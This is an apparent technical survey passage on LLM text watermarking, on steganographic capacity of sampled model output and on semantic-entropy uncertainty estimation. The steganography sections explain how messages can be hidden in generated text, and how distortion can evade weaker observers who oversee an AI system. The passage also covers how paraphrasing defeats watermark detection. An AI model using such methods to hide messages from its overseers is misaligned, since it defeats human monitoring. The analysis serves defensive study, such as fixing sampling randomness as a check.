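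Unlike the Gumbel sampler, textGrain leaves part of the draw random even when the key is fixed, and an "entropy budget" controls how much randomness the watermark may use. Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, gave a simplified example to the journalist Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. A model describing the weather gives "warm" and "cold" a probability of 50% each. Half of all keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a probability of 50%.

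For anyone who knows the key, the choice now has 0.88 bits of entropy instead of 1, so the watermark has removed 0.12 bits. The Gumbel sampler would remove the whole bit. A detector that counted how often the favoured word appeared would have an expected z-score of 4 after 100 such choices.

The same scheme can change the probabilities far less when one token has a probability of 99%. Half of the keys can raise that to at most 100%, so the other half can lower it only to 98% if the average is to stay at 99%. The favoured token then appears 51% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance, and the detector would need 40,000 tokens. A larger entropy budget would not help, because the model's own probabilities set the limit.

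OpenAI's actual settings are unknown. *TextSeal2* (2026), which had to rebuild textGrain for a comparison, notes that OpenAI's report included no code and did not specify two of the method's parameters.

### Detection rates by subject and language

OpenAI reports that, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. According to Rijo, OpenAI described the rates as "substantially lower" for text that allows less choice of words, such as mathematics.

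For SynthID-Text, the closest substitute is a test of the public code. Nemecek and colleagues ran its distortion-free version on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of unwatermarked texts. In prose, it found 39% of the watermarked texts at 200 tokens for both models, and 59% (Gemma) and 56% (Llama) at 400. At 200 tokens, where the Code's full obligation begins, this detector missed most of the watermarked prose, and OpenAI's missed about a fifth of the psychology passages. The two results don't allow a fair comparison of the designs, because the models, texts and scoring rules all differed.

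Both sets of figures also rise more slowly with length than they would if every passage had the same signal per token. In that case, doubling the length would raise 80% to about 98% and 39% to about 72%. The actual increases are probably smaller because passages differ in entropy, and the most predictable ones remain hard to detect even at twice the length.

The open SynthID-Text detector did little better than chance on code, with an AUC of 0.55 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. The programs were also short. Fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens, so almost none of them would need a watermark under Freshfields' reading of the Code.

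The same experiment tested the complaint that watermarks break code. Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, a small but statistically significant loss. A distortion-free watermark shouldn't lower the pass rate when averaged over many keys, so the loss may come from the particular key used. A fixed key favours the same tokens whenever the same few tokens precede them, which happens often in code, so one key can lower the pass rate slightly by chance. Repeating the test with many keys would show whether this is the cause.

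No provider had reported quality or detection rates by language as of September 2026, according to Nemecek and colleagues. It is unclear whether the gaps between languages in research models also exist in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. Li told Fan that textGrain should in principle work in any language, but that settings tuned on English do not transfer directly to Chinese and the entropy budget needs recalibrating. Nobody appears to have independently tested any deployed text watermark, by language or by task.

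Editing lowers detection further. Fan reports that for 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut textGrain's detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Synonyms exist mainly where the model had a choice, so these edits change the tokens that carry the signal. The pseudorandom numbers for each token depend on the four tokens before it, so each edit also spoils the numbers for the next four tokens. If edits fall at random on 10% of the tokens, 59% of tokens remain unchanged along with the four before them. If edits fall on 25%, that share drops to 24%.

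### False positives on code

A detector can also flag text that has no watermark. Dao, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), using 1,000 random keys per watermark and, for most collections, 10,000 unwatermarked texts. The target false-positive rate was 1%.

They also tested SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector, which uses a trained scoring rule instead of a plain average. Its scores have no known distribution for unwatermarked text, so users must set the threshold from examples. With a threshold set on web pages, the detector worked well on other web pages from the same collection. On Python code, all 1,000 keys had false-positive rates above 1.5%, and the average key flagged more than a third of the programs. People who rely on this detector could therefore wrongly accuse many programmers, even though watermarked code is hard to detect.

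This failure comes from applying a threshold to a different kind of text from the one it was set on. Predictable text alone doesn't explain it, because with the plain average and a theoretical threshold, no more than 5.1% of SynthID-Text's keys exceeded 1.5% on any of the text collections. A provider could set separate thresholds for code and prose. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses the Bayesian detector but cannot confirm it.

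For textGrain, which also had to be rebuilt, the false-positive rate averaged the intended 1.00% over all keys, but on the worst text collection, 4.5% of keys had a rate above 1.5%. Because a provider normally uses one key for a long time, a provider with such a key would flag too many human texts until it replaced the key.

Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold, which works for any detector whose false-positive rate is correct on average over keys. To keep the overall risk at 1%, the detector should flag a text only if its p-value is at most 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%. At most 0.5% of keys can then have a false-positive rate above 0.5%, because otherwise the average over all keys would exceed 0.0025%. With this threshold, no key of any watermark they could apply it to had a false-positive rate above 1.5%, and the rebuilt textGrain detector still found 99.9% of watermarked texts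 of 1,000 tokens.

The stricter threshold lowers the detection rate more for short texts. Lowering the p-value threshold from 1% to 0.0025% raises the required z-score from 2.3 to about 4.1. If textGrain's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for watermarked and unwatermarked text, this change would cut OpenAI's detection rate for 200-token psychology passages from 80% to roughly 19%.

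## How much hidden information sampled text can carry

Steganography hides the fact that a message was sent, which an observer can still see if the message is only encrypted. In the standard scenario, which Gustavus Simmons described in 1984, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads.

The entropy of sampled text limits the length of a message hidden in it, because the receiver, who has the same model, prompt and key as the sender, must recover every secret bit from the tokens. A watermark detector only has to decide whether the text is watermarked.

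### What counts as undetectable

Christian Cachin gave the strictest definition in 1998. As Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, it compares the probability of each text x without a hidden message, P(x), with its probability when there may be one, Q(x):

D = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In that case the hidden message is perfectly secure, because no test can do better than guessing, however much computing power it uses. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed a weaker standard that covers only efficient tests. Practical methods are designed to meet this standard because they use pseudorandom numbers, which look random only to an observer with limited computing power.

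Divergence adds up over the tokens of a text. An observer who has to say whether a text contains a message, when both answers are equally likely, is right at most this share of the time:

1/2 + 1/2 × √(D × ln 2 / 2)

Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, tested arithmetic coding, an older method, on GPT-2 and measured an average divergence of 0.00195 bits per token from the model's ordinary output. A 128-bit message took about 22 tokens. At that length, if half of the texts carry a message, an observer can correctly judge whether a text has one at most 56% of the time. Over 500 tokens with the same divergence per token, the limit would be 79%.

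Both definitions use the model's own output as the baseline. A perfectly secure text can still look machine-written, and a warden who expects letters written by people would notice it.

### The entropy bound

Suppose the message M consists of n random bits, K is the key and X is the finished text. The receiver can work out M from X and K, so

n = H(M) = H(M | K) ≤ H(X | K) ≤ H(X)

The key is independent of the message, so knowing it doesn't change the message's entropy. Given the key, the text determines the message, so the message cannot have more entropy than the text has given the key. Knowing the key cannot raise the text's entropy, so the message's entropy is at most H(X), the entropy of the text without the key. If hiding the message doesn't change the distribution of the text, H(X) is the entropy of the model's normal output.

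A text of 500 tokens can hide at most 500 bits on average if the entropy is 1 bit per token, which is enough for 62 characters at 8 bits each. If the entropy is 0.1 bits per token, the limit is 50 bits, or 6 characters. Compressing the message first fits more words into the same number of bits.

Some texts can carry less than the average, so a sender who needs to fit n bits into every text faces a stricter limit. With a given key, each text stands for only one of the 2ⁿ equally likely messages, so it cannot appear more often than that message does. No text can then have a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, which means n is at most the min-entropy of the whole text. In the earlier example of a model that gives a fixed refusal half the time, the sender can count on no more than 1 bit per response.

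### Why rejection sampling needs min-entropy

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn also showed that a sender who can draw samples can hide a message without knowing any probabilities. In a simple version of their method, a keyed function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token. The sender draws a token and uses it if its bit matches the next secret bit. Otherwise the sender draws once more and uses the second token, whatever its bit. An error-correcting code repairs the bits that come out wrong.

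If the function's values look random and change at every step, each token keeps its original probability, because the sender rejects the first draw half the time regardless of which token it is. The second draw only helps if it gives a different token. The chance of the right bit is therefore

1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where C is the collision probability. One layer of SynthID-Text's tournament has the same expected score. C is never larger than the probability of the likeliest token, 2^(−H_min), so a minimum level of min-entropy guarantees a minimum level of accuracy.

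Shannon entropy gives no such guarantee. Suppose a source produces one particular text 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of 2⁶⁰⁰ long texts at random. It has about 6 bits of entropy, but two draws are nearly always identical, so the sender gets the right bit only 50.5% of the time.

Drawing until the bit matches would not solve the problem. With the uneven pair from the background section (0.99 and 0.01), the likely token has the wrong bit half the time. In those cases, a sender who kept drawing would use the rare token whenever it had the right bit, so the rare token would appear about 25% of the time overall instead of 1%.

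The two-draw version wastes most of the entropy. With the even pair (0.5 and 0.5), 62.5% of the bits are right. An ideal error-correcting code could then carry only 0.046 bits per token, about 5% of the entropy. With the uneven pair, it could carry 0.00007 bits per token, less than 0.1% of the entropy.

### Turning random bits into tokens

A sender who knows the probabilities can do much better by running data compression in reverse. A compressor turns predictable text into bits that look random. Entropy coding for steganography starts with random-looking bits, which the sender gets by encrypting the message, and turns them into text with the model's probabilities. Suppose the model has four options for the next token:

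| Token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 1/2 | 0 |
| cold | 1/4 | 10 |
| mild | 1/8 | 110 |
| wet | 1/8 | 111 |

The sender reads bits from the encrypted message until they match a row, then writes that row's token. The first bit is 0 half the time, so "warm" appears half the time, and the other tokens also keep exactly their original probabilities. If the same four options came up for three consecutive tokens, the bits 110010 would give "mild", "warm", "cold". Each token carries an average of 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 2 × 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits, which equals the entropy.

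This works perfectly only when every probability is a power of 1/2. With the uneven pair, each token would need at least one bit, so random bits would produce the rare token half the time.

Range coding avoids this by treating the whole message as one large number. In Yan and Murawaki's example, a 16-bit message is the number 20,219, out of 65,536 possible values. The first token has a probability of 0.65, so it covers the first 65% of the range, from 0 to about 42,598. The message falls in this part, so the sender picks that token and then divides the part among the possible next tokens. The first token conveys log₂(1/0.65), or 0.62 bits. No token has to carry a whole number of bits, and the message is complete once the surprisals add up to about 16 bits.

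A basic version still distorts the probabilities slightly, because each token's part of the range must contain a whole number of possible messages. This hardly matters when 65,536 messages remain, but when only three remain, a token with probability 0.01 gets either none or one of them, so its probability becomes 0 or 1/3. Yan and Murawaki therefore shift the message's number around the remaining range by a shared pseudorandom amount before each token. This makes the number equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so each token keeps exactly its original probability. The receiver reverses the shifts at the end.

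The security proof covers the choice of tokens better than the end of the text, because it compares the output with ordinary samples of the same length. The program stops when the message is complete, and the published samples break off mid-sentence, one of them after "The first thing". An observer who knows where the model normally ends an answer could find such texts suspicious. Yan and colleagues list abrupt endings among the field's open problems.

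### How much entropy each method uses

Methods that keep the model's probabilities can still waste entropy if the receiver must decode each token separately. Meteor, which Kaptchuk and colleagues introduced in 2021, masks the message with new pseudorandom bits at every step and reads the result as a number between 0 and 1 that selects the token. The receiver recovers only the leading bits shared by all the numbers that would have given the same token. Suppose one token covers the numbers from 0 to 0.65 and another covers the rest. In binary, the numbers below 0.65 can begin with 0 or 1, so if the first token is chosen, the receiver recovers nothing. If the second is chosen, the receiver recovers one bit, since all its numbers begin with 1. This happens 35% of the time, so the average is 0.35 bits per token, although the entropy is 0.93 bits.

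Discop (Ding and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of the distribution, each shifted by a different amount, and uses the secret bits to choose a copy. Both parties know the random number for the step, so the receiver can identify the copy if each one would have given a different token. When copies give the same token, the sender can't embed as many bits. With two copies, the even pair always carries 1 bit, but the uneven pair carries a bit only 2% of the time, so the average number of bits carried falls 50-fold while entropy falls twelvefold. A sorted version splits the choice of token into a series of two-way choices, which wastes much less capacity.

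Minimum-entropy coupling (de Witt and colleagues, 2023) hides messages by minimising the entropy of a coupling, which is a joint distribution of messages and tokens that leaves the probabilities of each unchanged. The lower this joint entropy, the more information a token carries about the message. The published method, iMEC, processes the message in blocks and can occasionally decode it incorrectly.

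Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, let the receiver postpone deciding which message was sent. Both parties keep a list of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) possible messages. At each step, they use shared pseudorandom numbers to draw a separate token for every message on the list. The sender outputs the token drawn for the true message, and both parties delete every message with a different token. A token with probability 1/4 leaves about a quarter of the list, so it conveys 2 bits. When the list gets too short, they replace each remaining message with two longer ones, one with a 0 added and one with a 1. The true message ends with 20 bits that the receiver already knows, which identify it among the messages left.

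The table shows the share of the available entropy that each method used. Both teams sampled at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. Yan and Murawaki had GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B continue web text, while Pang and Bai had the other three models answer chat prompts. SparSamp is a 2025 method that also collects evidence over several tokens.

| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
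| Meteor | 72% | 69% | 63% | 59% | 54% |
| Meteor, sorted | 82% | 82% | 64% | 60% | 54% |
| Discop | 39% | 43% | 40% | 44% | 48% |
| Discop, sorted | 95% | 96% | 80% | 85% | 77% |
| Minimum-entropy coupling | 71% | 72% | – | – | – |
| SparSamp | 97% | 98% | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| Range coding with shifts | 100% | 101% | – | – | – |
| List decoding | – | – | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The figure of 101% comes from sampling error. Range coding also stayed close to 100% on GPT-2 for messages from 32 to 8,192 bits.

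Meteor and sorted Discop used a smaller share of the entropy on the chat prompts, where the models were nearly certain of many tokens. The two halves of the table are not exactly comparable, though, because Yan and Murawaki divided the hidden bits by average entropy, while Pang and Bai divided them by the surprisal of each text.

Meteor's figures also overstate how much information it can hide with perfect security. On GPT-2, Yan and Murawaki measured a divergence of about 0.04 bits per token, which they attribute to rounding. Pang and Bai still count Meteor among the provably secure methods.

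Their result also needs a small correction. They saw no decoding errors in 1,000 texts and give an upper limit of about one in a million on the chance of an error, but their proof applies this limit to each wrong message separately. The list can hold up to a million wrong messages, so guaranteeing the same limit overall would require an ending of about 40 bits. The extra 20 bits would use up about 3% of the capacity of a text with 640 bits of entropy.

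Pang and Bai also list the capacity that several methods can guarantee for a given average entropy H. Applied to 500 tokens, their formulas give these values:

| Method | Guaranteed bits per token | 500 tokens, H = 1 | 500 tokens, H = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bound | – | at most 500 | at most 50 |
| List decoding | H − 0.016 | 492 | 42 |
| Shimmer | 2H/3 − 0.2 | 233 | 0 |
| Meteor | H/2 − 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

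The value 0.016 assumes a security parameter of 128 and doesn't account for a longer ending. Shimmer, from 2025, carries some unused entropy over to later tokens. A method whose guaranteed minimum is zero bits can still carry information in practice. Meteor hid 0.36 bits per token in Llama 3's answers, whose entropy averaged only 0.67 bits per token. Even with such a low average, a few tokens that have many plausible options can carry several bits each.

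### One string, several token sequences

The receiver sees a string of characters, not the tokens the sender's model picked. The string "mistrust" may be a single token or "mis" followed by "trust". If the receiver's tokenizer splits it differently, the model computes different probabilities from that point on, and the rest of the hidden message is usually lost.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, point out that this lowers the bound. The entropy of the tokens splits into two parts:

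H(tokens) = H(string) + H(tokens | string)

Only the first part can carry a message, because the receiver can't see which of several token sequences produced the string. The loss is small in principle, since the model usually strongly prefers one way of splitting a word, but in practice it depends on how the two parties resolve the ambiguity.

Removing ambiguous candidate tokens makes decoding reliable but changes the distribution. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, one such method had a divergence of up to 6.25. SyncPool, a 2024 method, leaves the distribution unchanged. It groups tokens when one is the beginning of another, such as "mis" and "mistrust". The message determines only the group, and a shared pseudorandom number selects the token within it, so none of the entropy within the group can be used to carry the message.

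Feng and colleagues developed Look-ahead Sync, which uses shared random numbers only to choose between token sequences that form the same string so far. Longer candidates stay available for the next step. This takes more computation. With 128 candidates per step, the model ran about 2.4 times per English token and 1.5 times per Chinese token.

The tests of both methods used Llama 3 8B with English film reviews and Qwen2.5 7B with short Chinese reviews, at temperature 1. The table gives hidden bits per token with Discop as the coding method, either sorted or unsorted (which one is not reported). The first column of results is for texts generated without accounting for the ambiguity, so the receiver could not always decode them.

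| Language and candidates per step | Ambiguity ignored | SyncPool | Look-ahead Sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 16 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| English, 128 | 2.82 | 0.95 | 2.66 |
| Chinese, 16 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 1.57 |
| Chinese, 128 | 2.53 | 1.88 | 2.38 |

With 128 candidates, SyncPool lost 66% of the capacity in English but only 26% in Chinese. More candidates give the model more choice, but they also make it more likely that one token is the beginning of another. In English the second effect outweighed the first, so SyncPool hid fewer bits with 128 candidates than with 16.

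Look-ahead Sync lost about 6% in both Chinese and English with 128 candidates, and 5% in Chinese compared with 3% in English with 16. These results do not support the expectation that scripts without spaces suffer more. That expectation arises because many English tokens begin with a space, which shows where a new word starts, while a Chinese character can often either stand alone or join the next one in a longer token. The models, tokenizers and texts all differed between the two languages, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the script. A fair test would use one multilingual model on translations of the same texts.

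Differences in hardware can cause the same kind of failure. The same model may compute slightly different probabilities on another machine, and Yan and Murawaki warn that even small differences can make the receiver decode the wrong message. The measured capacities therefore depend on the sender and receiver being able to reproduce the probabilities exactly.

### Measured capacity by model, text and language

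The next table gives the measured capacities of range coding, list decoding and Look-ahead Sync, which are designed to leave the distribution unchanged. All tests used temperature 1.

| Model | Text | Method | Entropy, bits per token | Hidden bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Web text | Range coding | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| OPT 1.3B | Web text | Range coding | 4.67 | 4.70 |
| Llama 2 7B | Web text | Range coding | 3.52 | 3.57 |
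| Qwen2 7B | Chat answers | List decoding | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | Chat answers | List decoding | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | Chat answers | List decoding | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | English film reviews, 128 candidates | Discop, Look-ahead Sync | – | 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Short Chinese reviews, 128 candidates | Discop, Look-ahead Sync | – | 2.38 |

The entropy values for chat answers are slightly uncertain. Pang and Bai's printed formula multiplies each chosen token's surprisal by its probability, which cannot give more than 0.53 bits, so their values must come from a different calculation. The values are still plausible, because the perplexities of ordinary answers in the same experiment, from 1.9 to 3.5, correspond to about 0.9 to 1.8 bits per token.

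In 500 tokens, GPT-2's web text could hide nearly 3,000 bits, while Llama 3's chat answers could hide only about 335. Llama 3's film reviews hid four times as many bits per token as its chat answers, even though the sampler could choose from only 128 tokens at each step. The kind of text therefore probably explains part of the gap between GPT-2 and Llama 3. Instruction tuning, which usually lowers entropy, may explain another part.

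These experiments do not compare temperatures on the same model, and none reports results for code or mathematics separately. The only languages they compare are English and Chinese, with different models. Yan and colleagues describe most recent methods as multilingual because the methods work with any language model, but this does not show how much hidden information text in a given language can carry.

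Entropy measurements can at least provide upper limits on how much information a text can hide. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B had about 0.36 bits of entropy per token when it answered science questions, so no perfectly secure method could hide more than about 180 bits in 500 tokens of such answers. Calculating a similar limit for code would require the average entropy of complete programs, including all the nearly certain tokens.

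### Messages that exceed the bound

Even when entropy is low, a sender willing to distort the text can exceed the bound. With the uneven pair, a sender could choose each of the two tokens half the time and hide 1 bit per token, about 12 times the bound. The divergence would be 0.92 bits per token, which is the 1 bit hidden minus the entropy.

An observer who knows the model's probabilities can easily detect such a message. Each token would provide an average of 2.3 bits of evidence, so after ten tokens the odds in favour of a hidden message would typically have risen by a factor of about ten million.

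Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, accept some distortion to gain capacity. Their method takes the eight most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. If the entropy of the rescaled probabilities is at least 1.8 bits, three secret bits choose one of the eight tokens. Otherwise the sampler picks a token normally. At the threshold, the token carries 3 bits but the candidates have only 1.8 bits of entropy, so the choice diverges from the rescaled probabilities by 1.2 bits.

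On Qwen2.5 7B at temperature 0.7, one method hid messages 15% to 17% as long as the text that carried them, compared with 4% to 6% for three other methods, including Meteor and Discop. It first compressed the messages with a language model, whereas the other methods used simpler encodings, and it hid nothing at low-entropy positions. The higher percentages therefore do not show that it exceeded the entropy of whole texts.

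Three trained classifiers distinguished these texts from ordinary samples with average accuracies between 49% and 57%. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as no better than guessing, though two of the three classifiers scored above 54% on every dataset. The classifiers were given only the text. An observer who could run the same model with the same prompt could check whether the eight most likely tokens appeared too evenly. The researchers acknowledge they have not proved the method secure.

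The entropy bound therefore limits how much a text can hide from an ideal observer overseeing an AI system, but it can hide more from a weaker observer. How much more depends on how well the observer knows the distribution of the model's usual output and how much text is available to test.

### Random numbers fixed in advance

The bound falls to zero when the sampler has no control over its random numbers. Suppose someone else fixes them before the model receives the prompt and later checks the text against them. The model's probabilities and the random numbers then determine every token. Given both, the text has zero entropy, so the sampler cannot hide even one bit without failing the check. This holds at any temperature and for any kind of text, but it doesn't rule out messages hidden through the prompt or the model's probabilities, which the check takes as given.

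A Gumbel watermark with a fixed key leaves no randomness in the choice of tokens for anyone who knows the key, whereas textGrain leaves part of the choice random.

An exact check requires the checker to reproduce exactly the probabilities used to generate the text. If its machine computes slightly different ones, the checker must accept either of two tokens wherever the random number falls very close to the boundary between them. If that happens at 1% of positions, a 500-token text would have about five such positions, which could carry at most 5 bits. Without the check, the same text could hide up to 500 bits if its entropy averages 1 bit per token.

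## Measuring uncertainty by sampling several answers

Sampling-based uncertainty estimates assume that a model that has learned a fact well should give much the same answer each time it is asked. A program asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign that they may be wrong. However, two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so comparing only their wording can overstate the disagreement.

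### Doubt about the answer and freedom of wording

The entropy of the text combines both kinds of difference. Each text has one meaning, so its entropy splits in the same way as that of a word and its synonyms:

H(text) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning)

Here "text" is the complete answer, so these are totals, not rates per token. The first part is the semantic entropy, which measures doubt about what to answer. The second is the average freedom of wording once the answer is settled. Two simple cases show how misleading the sum can be:

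| Case | Text entropy | Semantic entropy | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain answer, eight equally likely wordings | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Two equally likely answers, one wording each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Text entropy ranks the certain answer as the more doubtful of the two.

Most real cases mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the text entropy is 1.36 bits. The first two answers mean the same thing, and merging them leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which give a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits. If the second answer had been "Rome", the text entropy would still be 1.36 bits, but all of it would be uncertainty about the answer.

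Text entropy also tends to grow with length, since a longer answer contains more choices. Many researchers therefore average the log probability over the tokens. An answer of ten tokens with probability 0.8 each is then scored as 0.8 instead of 0.11. Averaging makes long and short answers easier to compare, but it doesn't separate meaning from wording. Kuhn and colleagues also note that it has little theoretical justification.

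### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined it. The later version has four steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50. Only the random seed changes. One more answer, at temperature 0.1, serves as the model's best answer, and the researchers check whether that one is correct.
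2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. It compares each answer with the first member of every existing group, and the answer joins a group if each of the two implies the other. Otherwise it starts a new group. The comparison includes the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement that could imply anything.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and divides by the total, so that the groups' probabilities sum to one.
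4. It computes the entropy of these probabilities.

If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can be used instead. Ten answers that split into groups of seven, two and one have a semantic entropy of 1.16 bits. The entropy is zero when all ten agree and log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, when no two agree. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version worked about as well as the one that uses the model's probabilities.

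The original paper's formula for sampled answers wrongly averaged the surprisal of the groups with equal weight, however rare a group was. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that gives 1.74 bits, although two outcomes cannot have more than 1 bit of entropy. The 2024 version weights each group's surprisal by the group's probability, which gives the correct 0.47 bits.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the texts into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the program computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

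### The original results

The usual test is the AUC, which here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one.

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT 30B, a base model from Meta. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.83. Just counting the different meanings among the model's ten answers gave 0.79. That count averaged 3.89 when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. On CoQA, where the model can read a passage that contains the answer, the AUC was 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for the count.

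Farquhar and colleagues averaged results over 30 combinations of question sets and Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised text entropy and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. They aimed to detect errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong, which they call confabulations. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the correct protein variant in one sample and a different variant in the next.

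### Newer comparisons

Semantic entropy has lost most of this lead. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's visible output, using two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with five samples per question. Over three sets of open-ended questions, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.761 and ranked tenth among eleven sampling methods. The best method, which checks the model's answer directly against each sample, reached 0.783, so the top ten were within 0.022 of each other.

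Asking the model once for several candidate answers, with probabilities that add up to 1, is much simpler than semantic entropy and did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.771. Averaging these probabilities over five samples raised the AUC to 0.825. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the two approaches sometimes give different final answers, but it suggests that extra samples are more useful when each one includes stated probabilities.

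*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that which uncertainty score works best depends heavily on the model. The study asked models for answers without any reasoning. On TriviaQA with Qwen3 4B, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.753, while the probability of the complete answer, which needs no further samples, reached 0.847. With the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, semantic entropy was slightly better, at 0.699 against 0.676. With Llama 3.2 1B, the answer's probability reached only 0.618, while counting the groups gave 0.809.

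Short answers may help to explain the result for Qwen3 4B. When a model replies with a bare name or date, the wording can vary little, so it has little effect on text-based scores. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) had models answer in full sentences, so short answers cannot explain its findings. Among eleven scores, plain text entropy ranked third or fourth at spotting wrong answers, and semantic entropy ranked between seventh and last. The ranking is based on how often one score beat another, not by how much, so the gaps may be small. Still, it reverses the order that Farquhar and colleagues found with older models and a very similar prompt.

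| Comparison | Semantic entropy | Alternative | AUC of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues, OPT 30B, TriviaQA | 0.83 | Number of groups | 0.79 |
| Farquhar and colleagues, average | 0.790 | Text entropy | 0.691 |
| Wang and Zhang, average | 0.761 | Stated probability, asked once | 0.771 |
| Ou and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.699 | Number of groups | 0.701 |
| Ou and colleagues, Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.753 | Number of groups | 0.757 |
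| Ou and colleagues, Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.753 | Probability of the answer | 0.847 |

Grouping answers by meaning still looks worthwhile, since several of the strongest newer scores are also based on comparing meanings. However, computing an entropy from the groups seems to add little to counting the groups.

### Too few samples

Ten sampled answers often miss the rarer meanings, which then add nothing to the estimate. Suppose a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. The semantic entropy is 0.29 bits, but ten samples will all agree about 60% of the time, making the estimate zero. With five samples, this happens 77% of the time. If a question has 64 equally likely answers with different meanings, the semantic entropy is 6 bits, but the estimate from ten samples cannot exceed 3.32 bits.

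On average, the estimate is therefore too low. McCabe and colleagues correct it with a method from ecology, where researchers face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen yet. For n answers with k different meanings, of which f₁ appeared only once, the estimated number of meanings is

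k × n / (n − f₁)

Suppose ten answers form groups of five, two, one, one and one. Then k is 5 and f₁ is 3, and the formula gives 50/7, or about 7.1, meanings. The sample therefore contains an estimated 5/7.1, or 0.7, of all meanings.

The correction multiplies each group's share of the answers by this coverage, which leaves room for the unseen meanings. It then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that share would appear at all in n answers:

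H = −Σ c p_i log₂(c p_i) / (1 − (1 − c p_i)ⁿ)

Here p_i is the group's share and c is the coverage. The formula gives rare groups extra weight to account for other rare meanings that did not appear in the sample. In the example, the correction raises the estimate from 1.96 to 2.61 bits.

The formula for the number of meanings divides by zero when all ten answers differ. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use a second estimate, based on how strongly the answers imply one another. Otherwise, they use the larger of the two estimates.

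The correction was tested on five models and four sets of questions, with semantic entropy from 100 samples taken as the true value. With ten samples, the corrected estimate had the smallest average error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The improvement was largest on biomedical questions, where the mean squared error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. The correction also made entropy better at spotting wrong answers, raising it to fourth or fifth place in the ranking, but the estimated number of meanings, used alone as a score, did at least as well.

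### Errors in grouping

In this decomposition, splitting one meaning into two groups counts some of the wording's entropy as semantic entropy. If every wording had its own group, semantic entropy would equal text entropy. Merging different meanings into one group lowers semantic entropy and hides real uncertainty.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a false alarm, in which Llama 2 70B correctly answered that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998. Two of the three sampled answers they list give the full date, and one gives only the year. Because the year alone doesn't imply the full date, the method put the two kinds of answer into separate groups. A two-to-one split has 0.92 bits of entropy, although the answers don't contradict each other.

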